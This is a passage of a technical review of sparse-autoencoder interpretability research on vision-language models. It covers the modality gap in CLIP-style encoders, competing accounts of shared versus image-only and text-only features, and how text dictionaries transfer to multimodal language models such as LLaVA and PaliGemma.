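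The matching-pursuit SAE produced no hierarchy on CLIP, although *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents it as a tool for studying hierarchical features. Once it has chosen a feature and subtracted its contribution, similar features have little left to explain, so they are rarely active together. The test for hierarchy requires features to be active together, so this SAE fails it almost by definition. Grandien and colleagues obtained a hierarchy for it by linking features in a different way, but the lower features were nearly always more general than the higher ones. A design that imposes a fixed tree during training had the same problem, and many of its lower features had no recognisable meaning.

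The 0.9 threshold does not catch a milder form of absorption, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption and found it in a substantial number of groups for every SAE from which they could build a hierarchy. A weak activation of the dog feature may therefore mean that the dog is hard to see, or that the poodle feature already represents most of it.

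## Features in the space shared by images and text

In Papadimitriou and colleagues' SAEs for four vision-language models, most features were active almost only on images or almost only on text. One might expect more shared features, such as a single dog feature active both on photographs of dogs and on captions that mention them, because a dual encoder gives an image and its caption similar vectors. The models still match images with captions well. Given 256 image-caption pairs from LAION, the base-size CLIP model finds the right partner 97 per cent of the time.

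### The modality gap

Images and text are called modalities, and a gap separates them in the shared space. Two random images are on average more similar to each other than a random image is to a random caption, and so are two random captions. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the distance between the average image vector and the average caption vector on LAION, using vectors of length one, and found that it ranged from 0.51 to 1.08 across six models. Earlier work attributes the gap to the narrow cones in which networks tend to place their vectors, to the dynamics of contrastive training, and to mismatched pairs in the training data.

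A gap need not interfere with matching. Suppose every image vector has the form $g + p$ and every caption vector the form $-g + q$, where $p$ and $q$ represent content and $g$ is a constant perpendicular to both. Then

$$(g + p)\cdot(-g + q) = p \cdot q - \lVert g \rVert^2.$$

If the part of an embedding that depends on modality is the same for every caption, removing it lowers every caption's similarity to an image by the same amount, so the best match stays the same. In real models, this part also varies between inputs, so removing it can change the ranking.

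### Scoring features and pairs of features

The modality score of a feature is the share of its average activation that comes from images:

$$M_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_k]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_k] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}[z_k]}.$$

A score near 1 means a feature is image-only, a score near 0 means it is text-only, and a score around 0.5 means it is shared. Dhimoïla and colleagues average the squared activations instead, which makes the score more extreme. If a feature is active equally often on both modalities but three times as strongly on images, it scores 0.75 without squaring and 0.9 with it. They count features with scores between 0.05 and 0.95 as shared.

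The bridge score, from Papadimitriou and colleagues, applies to a pair of features. For feature $i$ on the image side and feature $j$ on the caption side, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{caption}}\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The first factor is large when the two features are active together on matching images and captions, and the second is large when their directions are similar. Multiplying out the dot product of two reconstructions shows that, apart from the offset $b$, the bridge scores sum to the average dot product between an image's reconstruction and its caption's. Each bridge score is therefore the contribution of one pair of features to the alignment of images with text.

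### The first account: one-sided features in pairs

In all four models that Papadimitriou and colleagues studied, the modality scores cluster at 0 and 1. Some features score around 0.5, but they almost disappear when features are weighted by energy, because the features that contribute most to the reconstruction are nearly all image-only or text-only. Changing the training mixture from five images per caption to five captions per image changed the number of features for each modality, but the highest-energy features stayed much the same.

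On this account, pairs of one-sided features represent the meaning that images and text share. For example, an image-only feature for surfboards has high bridge scores with a cluster of text-only features for related descriptions. Although the image-only and text-only features are separate, their directions are similar enough to place the image and its caption close together in the shared space.

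Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested whether feature directions encode modality. They projected all the vectors onto one feature's direction at a time and measured how well the result separated images from captions. An accuracy of 1 means the direction points along the gap between images and text, and 0.5 means it carries no information about modality. The most energetic features often scored close to 1, but many others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, scored close to 0.5. A feature can be active only on images even though its direction hardly distinguishes images from text, which seems contradictory.

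### How the sparsity rule makes a feature one-sided

Papadimitriou and colleagues use the sparsity rule to explain the contradiction. In an example with invented numbers, the average image lies at $+0.4$ along the axis of the gap and the average caption at $-0.4$, so the distance between them is about what is found in CLIP on COCO. A dog feature has a direction almost perpendicular to this axis, with a cosine of 0.1, and its encoder weights equal its direction.

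1. The dog content adds 0.30 to the feature's score, both for a photograph of a dog and for its caption.
2. The slight tilt adds $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ for the photograph and subtracts 0.04 for the caption. The scores are now 0.34 and 0.26.
3. BatchTopK applies one cut-off to the whole batch. If it falls at 0.30, the feature is active on the photograph and silent on the caption.

Here a difference of 0.08 in the score determines whether the feature is active. However, the direction is a poor classifier of modality: if the rest of the score varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.15, it classifies modality correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

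The caption's reconstruction now lacks its dog content, so training can reduce the error by learning a second dog feature, tilted slightly the other way. That feature scores 0.34 on the caption and 0.26 on the photograph, so it is text-only. The two features have a high bridge score because their directions have a cosine of 0.98 and they are active on matching pairs. The effect can therefore produce the pattern in the data, but Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate it with a diagram and do not measure how many features it accounts for.

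### The rival account: shared features carry the signal

Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs hide shared features that the model does have. They start from what they call the Iso-Energy assumption: if a concept is truly shared, its feature should have the same average squared activation on images as on text. To favour such features, they add a small penalty to a matching-pursuit SAE:

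$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\cos\big(z^{\text{image}}, z^{\text{caption}}\big)\big].$$

The loss falls when an image and its caption activate the same features in similar proportions. This is a stronger condition than the assumption, which concerns only averages over the dataset. The weight $\beta$ is about $10^{-4}$. On CLIP, smaller values had almost no effect, and above $10^{-3}$ some features became active on every input. Such features make any two sets of activations more similar but carry no information about the content.

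They first tested the penalty on artificial vectors built from known features, with similarities like CLIP's and 20 active features per vector. In one dataset, each shared concept had the same direction in both modalities, and in the other, the directions differed. The table gives the distance between the learned and true directions (lower is better), followed by how closely the activations match the true ones (higher is better).

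| Artificial data | Plain SAE | Aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction in both modalities | 0.396; 0.29 | 0.184; 0.52 |
| Different directions | 0.197; 0.83 | 0.185; 0.81 |

A plain SAE can split a shared concept into separate image and text features, so features that respond to only images or only text don't prove that the model lacks shared ones. The penalty also did no harm where the directions differed. Even with the penalty, the activations in the first dataset matched the ground truth only moderately well.

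### Results on six models

For real models, Dhimoïla and colleagues add up the bridge scores of all pairs that include at least one shared feature, then divide by the total for pairs of one-sided features. If this alignment ratio is above 1, shared features are involved in most of the alignment. The table compares plain and aligned SAEs with about 20 active features. Its last column, calculated from the ratio, gives the share of the combined bridge score that still comes from one-sided pairs in the aligned SAE. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP.

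| Model | Explained variance | Alignment ratio | Left to one-sided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 85.9% → 83.7% | 0.327 → 4.232 | 19% |
| CLIP, large | 79.3% → 78.7% | 1.566 → 4.086 | 20% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 75.4% → 74.2% | 4.072 → 16.02 | 6% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 75.5% → 74.7% | 8.737 → 16.58 | 6% |
| SigLIP | 78.8% → 78.4% | 1.370 → 2.182 | 31% |
| SigLIP 2 | 88.4% → 88.5% | 0.713 → 1.475 | 40% |

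The ratio rises 13-fold in the base CLIP model but only 1.6- to 3.9-fold in the other five, so the paper is wrong to describe a rise of more than an order of magnitude across models. The claim that shared features carry the entire alignment signal is also too strong for SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Even without the added penalty, the ratio was above 1 in four of the six models, which counts against the first account.

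Most features in the aligned SAEs are shared and have moderate energy. A few one-sided features have very high energy, and these are near-copies of one another. In the text-only group, the average cosine similarity between directions is 0.96, and no two features are ever active together. At least one is active on 46 per cent of all inputs, which is nearly every caption, so the group acts as a constant offset for text. The image-only group does the same for images. This may also partly explain the first account's result, since features that encode a constant offset would dominate any energy-weighted count. Weaker one-sided features respond to things like badly cropped pictures or lists of names in captions.

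### Removing the one-sided features

If one-sided features only encode modality, deleting them should close the gap and leave matching intact. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this by setting these features' activations to zero and rebuilding the vectors from the shared features alone. For each test, the table gives accuracy with the original vectors, with the full SAE reconstruction, and with the shared features only. The LAION and COCO tests involve finding the right partner among 256 pairs, while the ImageNet test involves classifying photographs by comparing them with class descriptions.

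| Model | LAION | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 97 → 88 → 76 | 71 → 53 → 43 | 60 → 35 → 34 |
| CLIP, large | 97 → 91 → 89 | 74 → 57 → 54 | 73 → 47 → 48 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 98 → 95 → 93 | 77 → 62 → 58 | 63 → 40 → 40 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 98 → 96 → 96 | 81 → 68 → 63 | 72 → 50 → 52 |
| SigLIP | 96 → 91 → 90 | 81 → 64 → 58 | 73 → 47 → 48 |
| SigLIP 2 | 36 → 31 → 31 | 81 → 64 → 60 | 75 → 45 → 46 |

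The paper's conclusion that removing features does not harm performance holds for ImageNet, where accuracy rises slightly in most models, but not for COCO, where performance falls by 3 to 10 percentage points. The base CLIP model also loses 12 points on LAION. In most cases, reconstruction alone lowers performance more than removing features does. On ImageNet, it lowers accuracy by 22 to 30 points before any features are removed, so the experiment provides little evidence about the information that the SAE failed to capture.

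Removing the one-sided features reduces the distance between the average image vector and the average caption vector on LAION from 0.72 to 0.04 in the base CLIP model. The Wasserstein distance, a stricter measure, is how far the image vectors would have to move on average for their distribution to match that of the captions. Averaged over the six models, it falls by only a third, from 0.79 to 0.52. Some of the remaining distance may be due to sampling, because two finite samples from the same distribution also differ. Subtracting each modality's average vector gives slightly better accuracy than removing features but lowers the Wasserstein distance only to 0.69, so the one-sided features contain more than a constant offset.

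Shared features also help when a user searches with a photograph and a written change to it, such as a photograph of a red shoe with the text "is not red but blue". Adding the whole text vector to the image vector gives a query vector unlike those of real images. For SigLIP, a simple classifier could tell the two apart 99 per cent of the time. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the text's shared features, the classifier's success rate fell to 70 per cent, and retrieval improved slightly, from 79.4 to 81.2 per cent.

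They acknowledge that the penalty is sensitive to its weight, that all these interventions use reconstructions rather than the original vectors, and that they tested only dual encoders.

### Does the penalty find shared features or make them?

Both accounts accept that the gap exists and that the most energetic features are one-sided. They disagree about what carries the common meaning: pairs of separate features, or features active on both sides. This is partly a disagreement about how to describe the same vectors. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a fully one-sided dictionary can always be turned into one with shared features, provided that each image and its caption have a positive dot product. If $p$ is an image-only direction, $q$ a text-only direction and $\rho = p \cdot q$ is positive, then

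$$q = \rho\, p + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\; r,$$

where $r$ is perpendicular to $p$. The caption can now use $p$, which it has in common with the image, plus a new text-only feature $r$. The reconstruction is exactly as good as before and takes one more active feature. The general proof adds one feature to the dictionary for every image-caption pair, so it is no recipe for training. But it does mean that reconstruction quality alone cannot settle which description is right.

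Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between $p$ and $q$ in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained one SAE on images and another on captions, then picked the feature in each SAE that best identified each of 65 COCO object categories. The average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Training noise does not explain this, because matched features from two image SAEs, or from two caption SAEs, were closer together. The angle is also far larger than the thresholding effect requires, since the two dog directions in the earlier example were only about 11 degrees apart. The model itself therefore seems to use different directions for images and text for many concepts.

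Lee and colleagues then analyzed how an alignment penalty affects such a concept in a simplified SAE with one concept and one active feature. If the penalty's weight is below $2(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the concept's image and text directions, the best dictionary keeps the two directions separate. Above that weight, the penalty makes the best dictionary merge them into a single shared feature halfway between, and the reconstruction loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared length, or about a quarter at the average cosine of 0.489.

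Their result does not apply directly to the aligned SAEs. The penalty in their model uses raw activations, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues scale the activations first. In addition, explained variance fell by at most 2.2 points in the six models, less than one would expect if the penalty had merged many directions 61 degrees apart. With 20 active features, an SAE can instead combine a shared feature with a one-sided correction, as in the proof.

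The choice of SAE also affects the measured alignment. With CLIP dictionaries 64 times wider than the representation and 50 active features, Dhimoïla and colleagues measured an alignment ratio of 2.69 for the aligned SAE and 2.71 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with no penalty. In their narrower dictionaries, the BatchTopK ratio was only 0.97.

Images and captions probably do have related directions, and the penalty probably selects a description that makes the relation visible. This would not show that CLIP stores one direction per concept. Shuffling the captions among the images before training would test the explanation directly. If training still produced as many shared features, the penalty would be creating them.

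### Group-sparse autoencoders

For some purposes the origin of shared features matters less than having them. A user who wants to search images by strengthening a feature in a text query needs that feature to mean the same thing on both sides. Kaushik and colleagues encourage this with a different penalty on each pair:

$$\lambda \sum_k \sqrt{\big(z_k^{\text{image}}\big)^2 + \big(z_k^{\text{caption}}\big)^2}.$$

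If an image and its caption activate the same feature at strengths 3 and 4, the penalty is $5\lambda$. If they activate two different features at those strengths, the penalty is $7\lambda$. Training also masks the same random 20 per cent of features for the image and its caption, so both must be encoded using the same remaining features.

Researchers trained SAEs for CLIP with 8,192 features, 32 of them active, on CC3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned web images. To test how much of the alignment between images and text the SAEs preserve, they classified images by comparing the sparse activations directly, without reconstructing the vectors.

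| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| BatchTopK | 65.7% | 27.7% | 17.8% |
| Matryoshka (nested sparsity) | 58.7% | 16.6% | 18.5% |
| Group-sparse | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| Group-sparse with hiding | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| Original CLIP vectors | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The group-sparse SAEs gain 7 points on ImageNet, but their result is still little more than half of what CLIP's own vectors achieve. Part of the gain may come from another change, since these SAEs have separate offsets for images and text, while the standard SAE has one for both.

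Kaushik and colleagues also counted the features that were active on at least one image and at least one caption among 10,000 unseen pairs. For CLIP dictionaries trained on COCO, the count rose from 5,364 with the plain SAE to 6,909. For SigLIP 2, it rose from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288, and the number of features that were never active fell from 5,258 to 1,875. By this measure, about two thirds of the plain SAE's features for CLIP are already shared. This is consistent with the first account, because a feature that is active on thousands of images and a single caption counts as shared here but has a modality score near 1.

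Each feature's interpretability score is the average similarity, measured by a second CLIP model, between the images and captions that activate it, with strong activations given more weight. A feature that doesn't activate on both images and captions scores zero. Many more features scored highly in the group-sparse SAEs than in the plain one.

Lee and colleagues propose leaving the directions unchanged. They train separate SAEs for images and captions, then pair the features one to one so that the activations of each pair correlate as strongly as possible over the training data. They compare this method with both penalties, using the same total number of parameters and the sparse activations of the base CLIP model.

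| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Right caption ranked first, COCO | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| With Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| With group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The group-sparse penalty again improves classification but worsens reconstruction. The Iso-Energy penalty does not help here, but its developers tuned it for matching pursuit, and these SAEs use TopK. Pairing separate features gives by far the best retrieval, which favours the first account, of linked features, over a single shared direction. However, pairing assumes that each feature has exactly one partner, and the surfboard example suggests that this is often false.

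### Building sparsity into CLIP

*Sparse CLIP*, a Meta project, trains a sparse dual encoder from scratch. It keeps ordinary CLIP's training loss but makes two changes: the final projection is 72 times wider, with 55,296 outputs, and a ReLU sets negative outputs to zero.

Contrastive training with non-negative vectors favours sparse, shared features. The dot product of two such vectors cannot be negative, and it is zero only if no feature is active in both. The model therefore has to activate different features for a mismatched image and caption to push them as far apart as possible, and the same features for a matching pair to bring them together. The paper cites earlier proofs that this kind of training amounts to a form of non-negative matrix factorisation.

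The developers trained two large sparse models and an ordinary one on 2.2 billion MetaCLIP image-text pairs. They controlled sparsity by capping the learned scale $e^t$ in CLIP's loss, and set a lower cap for the sparser model.

| Model | Features active | Six general benchmarks | ImageNet | Six fine-grained benchmarks | Right caption first, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 75.1% | 78.0% | 80.4% | 62.7% |
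| Sparse | 0.66% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 81.0% | 59.9% |
| Sparser | 0.47% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 79.9% | 57.0% |

Classification accuracy is about the same on average, but caption retrieval gets worse as sparsity increases. The developers suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several things. The wider projection also adds 14 per cent to the image encoder's parameters, so part of the accuracy may come from those extra parameters.

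Clarity measures a feature's interpretability as the average similarity, judged by OpenAI's CLIP, between the images that activate it. On ImageNet, the sparser model scores 0.559, compared with 0.519 for one of the Prisma SAEs and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. On 800,000 MetaCLIP images, the scores are 0.557, 0.509 and 0.422. The comparison favors the sparser model because Clarity counts even very weak activations, and this Prisma SAE has over 900 active features per ImageNet image, against 344 for the sparser model. One of Prisma's TopK SAEs, with 64 active features, would have been a harder test.

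Most features in the sparser model are shared between images and text, as measured by the same modality score that had shown one-sided features in ordinary CLIP. Most were already shared after 1 per cent of training, although their meanings continued to change. One feature responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, and finally to David Beckham. A model can therefore represent images and text with common features while losing little classification accuracy. This does not establish that ordinary CLIP does so, and the developers say that findings from their sparse models do not transfer directly to existing dense ones.

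## Features inside multimodal language models

Image and text tokens pass through the same layers of a multimodal language model, whereas a dual encoder only has to bring images and text together at its output. A single dictionary can therefore decompose both kinds of token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using only text. The features also responded to images, an early sign that images and text share features in these models. Rajaram and colleagues cite a Golden Gate Bridge feature as an example.

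Claude therefore represented at least some image content along the same directions it used for text. A dictionary for one middle layer could not show where in the model this overlap begins. Later work has examined many layers of models with public weights.

### From the picture to the answer

In a model such as LLaVA, researchers can apply a dictionary to the image encoder, to the output of the connector that turns the encoder's patch vectors into image tokens, or to any layer of the language model. A dictionary on the encoder shows which features the encoder represents, but not how the language model uses them. A dictionary on the connector's output shows which features of the image enter the language model. Inside the language model, researchers can apply a dictionary to image tokens, text tokens or both. The question and answer usually come after the image, and each token receives information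 only from earlier ones, so information flows from the image tokens to the text tokens. A feature on a text token can therefore reflect something in the picture.

Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on LLaVA-1.5 at the connector's output and at layer 6 of the language model. In their examples, the main active regions of each picture were the same at both points, with additional patches active at layer 6. They also trained an SAE on a middle layer and found that similar features were active when LLaVA defined a clock and when it described a photograph of one. However, they took the features for the photograph from LLaVA's written description, not from the image tokens. The overlap therefore shows that LLaVA writes about a clock in a similar way in both cases, but it doesn't show that image and text tokens share features.

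### Training on images and text together

The most direct way to get a dictionary for both kinds of token is to train one on both. Rajaram and colleagues did this for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, training an SAE with about 32,000 features on each of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24.

To test whether sparse dictionaries contain recognisable visual concepts, researchers took the difference between the average image vectors of two ImageNet classes and rebuilt it from dictionary features. Fewer than 100 features approximated the difference well. A sum of 20 features worked about as well as the full difference for making the model describe images of one class as the other.

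Human raters found the SAE features only slightly easier to interpret than the model's neurons, a small gain given the resources needed to train the SAE. Someone also still has to work out what each new feature means. Dictionaries for text-only language models often already have feature descriptions, which is one reason to reuse them.

### Reading image tokens with an unchanged text dictionary

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 2B language model by training only a linear connector. They could then apply Gemma Scope, a published set of text SAEs for Gemma 2, unchanged to the image tokens at every layer.

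One study measured how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rebuilt the image tokens and how many features were active. It also took the three most active features for each picture, excluding very common ones, and used GPT-4o to check whether any of their existing descriptions matched something in the picture. In the early layers, the SAEs rebuilt image tokens poorly and used many features. All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26.

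Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are fully mapped onto language features at that point. The evidence does not fully support this, because one matching description out of three counts as a success. Testing the same descriptions against the wrong pictures would show how often they match by chance. The reconstruction error is also a plain squared distance, so it would be higher for image vectors that are simply longer than text vectors.

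Text dictionaries fit early layers poorly, so reusing one there requires either adapting the dictionary to the multimodal model or training the visual side to fit the dictionary.

### Adapting the dictionary

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, adapted published text dictionaries to three multimodal models.

| Multimodal model | Language model inside it | Features per layer | "Adapted" features |
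|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | Llama 3.1 8B | about 32,000 | about 5% |
| PaliGemma 2 | Gemma 2 2B | about 16,000 | about 20% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 1.7B | about 32,000 | about 13% |

They continued training each dictionary on 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2. At 576 image tokens per picture, that is about 29 million image tokens for LLaVA-MORE, a fiftieth of the tokens Rajaram and colleagues used for each SAE.

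Three SAE variants differed only in which tokens counted towards the loss: the full sequence, image tokens only, or text tokens only. A fourth SAE started from random values and used the full sequence. In LLaVA-MORE, the text-only variant had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the original dictionary. The image-only and full-sequence variants had higher errors, and their directions moved far from the originals in early layers but much less in deeper ones. The randomly initialized SAE did worst.

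The text-only variant had an easier task, because text tokens already resemble the data the original dictionary learned from. Its training ignored image tokens, so its ranking does not show that it is the best at interpreting images. Batra and colleagues chose it to compare the language model before and after multimodal training. The variant's features mostly keep their identity, so each has a counterpart in the original dictionary. Text tokens also take in information from the picture through attention.

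In the table, a feature counts as adapted if it is active on visual input and its direction is among the 25 per cent that turned furthest from the original. The percentages therefore depend on this cut-off, cannot exceed 25, and do not measure how much of each model changed.

A change in a feature's direction is also weak evidence that multimodal training changed the feature. In PaliGemma 2, the cut-off for counting a direction as changed is a cosine similarity of 0.881 with the original. When Batra and colleagues repeated the adaptation with a different random seed and data order, the same feature's two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and about 16 per cent of features fell below 0.9. Differences in the training text could also change directions, because the original dictionaries were trained on general text and the adapted ones on short questions. Continuing to train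 the original dictionary on the same questions, run through the original language model, would separate this effect from that of multimodal training.

Even so, the comparison helped find features with specific effects. Batra and colleagues looked for features that were more active on questions about spatial relations, then removed their directions from PaliGemma 2 at the text tokens. Removing features chosen by this activity alone lowered accuracy by 15.1 points on spatial questions and 25.9 on general ones. The full procedure also required features to be adapted and to stay active when a neutral prompt replaced the spatial question. Removing the features that met all these criteria lowered spatial accuracy by 12.3 points and general accuracy by only 0.1. They tested each feature on questions like those that activated it most, so its effect on spatial questions in general is probably smaller.

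Removing the same ten features had a smaller effect in a version of PaliGemma 2 from before its final round of training, lowering scores by 3.2 points on average. Batra and colleagues conclude that the model acquired much of this spatial ability during multimodal fine-tuning. But the earlier version could already process images, so the test is weak evidence about what the text-only language model contributed. The features also came from a dictionary fitted to the later version, which biases the comparison towards larger effects in that version.

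When the search was repeated on LLaVA-MORE with the dictionary trained from random initial values, removing the ten top-ranked spatial features hardly changed accuracy. Removing features from the adapted dictionary lowered it by 10.1 points. All ten features from the randomly initialized dictionary were active on every test question, so the ranking method may have failed rather than the dictionary. The result is not strong evidence against training from scratch, particularly with so little data.

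### Training the visual side to fit the dictionary

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the text dictionary alone and train the connector to produce image tokens that it can read. The image encoder and language model stay frozen. If $h_l$ is an image token's vector at layer $l$ and $\hat h_l$ is its reconstruction by the text SAE, the loss is

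$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert h_l - \hat h_l \rVert^2,$$

averaged over the image tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the answer, and $M$ is the set of layers with the added penalty, here the first five.

Experiments with VISTA used three encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA) and three language models. With the penalty, the sparse autoencoders reconstructed image tokens about as accurately and sparsely as text tokens from the first layer on. For DINOv2 with Gemma 2 2B, the share of images with a matching feature description roughly tripled on average. The match rate was similar on 500 images in styles unlike the training photographs.

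The penalty's effect on the model's answers varied. The table shows accuracy without and with the penalty on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, and POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture.

| Language model | Encoder | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 43.0% → 41.0% | 81.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 | 43.5% → 42.1% | 76.6% → 76.3% |
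| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 49.6% → 44.2% | 83.1% → 76.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | DINOv2 | 47.4% → 47.3% | 83.8% → 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 41.3% → 44.5% | 76.3% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DINOv2 | 41.0% → 51.6% | 76.6% → 84.2% |

Kravets and colleagues suggest that smaller language models lack the capacity to satisfy both parts of the loss. That does not explain why Gemma 9B with CLIP lost more than Gemma 2B did. The gains with Llama are also hard to interpret because, without the penalty, it scored below the much smaller Gemma 2B on GQA. Its connector may have trained badly.

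The encoder strongly affects whether features show where objects are. For images with a matching object feature, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the image token that most strongly activated the feature lay inside the object's labelled box. With Gemma 2B, it did 93 per cent of the time for DINOv2, 70 per cent for I-JEPA and 20 per cent for CLIP. In the many multimodal language models that use CLIP, a "cat" feature active on a patch may be a poor guide to where the cat is.

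VISTA makes a newly trained model easier to interpret, so it cannot be used to explain how an existing model works. It is also limited to concepts in the text dictionary, but it does not require training or labelling a new dictionary. Kravets and colleagues also suggest using VISTA to detect hallucinations, by looking for text features that nothing in the picture supports, but they leave this to future work.

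### The layers at which images and text share features

The studies disagree about where sharing begins, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Model | Measure of sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | CLIP with frozen Gemma 2 2B | text SAE can read image tokens | from about layer 18 of 26 |
| Kravets and colleagues, no penalty | frozen Gemma 2 (2B, 9B) | same | only in late layers |
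| Kravets and colleagues, no penalty | frozen Llama 3.1 8B | same | at no layer |
| Batra and colleagues | LLaVA-MORE | directions stay close when image tokens count in training | deeper layers |
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT | raters describe a feature's images and text alike | rises from layer 8 to 24 |

In Gemma and the LLaVA models, sharing is weakest in early layers and increases with depth. Llama is the exception, but it is also the model with the possible training problem. Rajaram and colleagues used a small sample, apparently 25 SAE features per layer, so the share measured at any one layer could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

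In *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings*, Feng, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in the last layer, where they trained SAEs for Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2-VL-7B, PaliGemma 2 and Chameleon and computed modality scores on COCO. Most features were active mainly on one modality, usually text, and fewer were shared than in CLIP or SigLIP 2. This need not contradict the rise in the middle layers. In a model that only writes text, no later layer uses the final vectors of the image tokens, so training puts little pressure on them to be organised in any particular way.

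Sharing may also increase after the model has finished using the image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT to zero at one layer at a time. Doing so in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference to their coherence. A coherent description can still misdescribe the picture, so some visual information could still be moving out of the image tokens after that layer. They also added directions to the image tokens to try to change the visual content the tokens represented. Directions derived from words worked no better than random ones, while directions derived from images worked well. A text feature that is active on an image token in a late layer may therefore describe the picture correctly without affecting the answer.

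### A dictionary that follows regions of the picture

SAEs for multimodal language models usually treat each image token independently, as SAEs for image encoders do. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) found that features in Qwen2.5-VL-7B often covered only part of an object or spread to unrelated patches. The paper's structured SAE adds penalties that encourage features to follow coherent regions.

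They divide each image into regions by grouping patches that attend strongly to one another, with some weight on how close together they are. The penalties ignore how strongly a feature is active and only count patches. If feature $k$ is active on $n_{gk}$ patches in region $g$, let $s_{gk} = \sqrt{n_{gk}}$. With $G$ regions and $c$ features, the penalties added to the TopK loss are

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{c}\sum_k \Big(\sum_g s_{gk}\Big)^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{G}\sum_g \sum_k s_{gk}.$$

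The left-hand term, exclusive sparsity, discourages a feature from spreading over several regions. A feature active on four patches of a bench and four of the grass behind it contributes $(2+2)^2 = 16$ before weighting, while a feature active on eight patches of the bench alone contributes 8. The right-hand term, group sparsity, encourages the same features to be active across the patches of a region. One feature active on all four patches of a region contributes 2, while four different features, each active on one patch, contribute 4 in total.

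Liao and colleagues measure the effect by comparing the patches where a feature is active with each region and keeping the highest overlap, which is the number of patches in both divided by the number in either. At layer 15, the average overlap rose from 0.516 with an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.594. Explained variance stayed above 0.99, and the number of active features fell from 256 to between 180 and 215 across the four layers tested.

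Overlap improves partly because the test uses the same kind of regions as the training penalty. These regions come from the model's own attention and have no human labels, unlike the regions used to test Spatial-SAE on DINOv2. A test against human-labelled objects would show whether the features also match objects that people recognise.

The two penalties also work against each other. In a separate comparison, exclusive sparsity alone raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.568 but lowered feature agreement between patches within a region from 0.199 to 0.080. Adding group sparsity raised agreement to 0.153, still below the ordinary SAE, but reduced the overlap to 0.555.

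Liao and colleagues also report better agreement between images and text, although the penalties apply only to images. They had other Qwen models describe what each feature responds to in pictures and in text, then judge whether the descriptions agree. The table compares the ordinary SAE with the structured one. Its last column is the product of the other two and gives the share of all describable features whose meanings match.

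| Layer | Features with both descriptions | Share of these that agree | Matching features overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

Among features with both descriptions, agreement improved at every layer. But fewer features had both, as many became image-only, so the overall share with matching meanings fell at three of the four layers. The ordinary SAE's share of matching features did not rise steadily with depth, unlike the human ratings for LLaVA-NeXT.

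In both SAEs, about two thirds of the features that had descriptions for both pictures and text meant different things in each. One feature in the structured SAE responded to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. Many studies count a feature as shared if it is active on both modalities, which would include this one.

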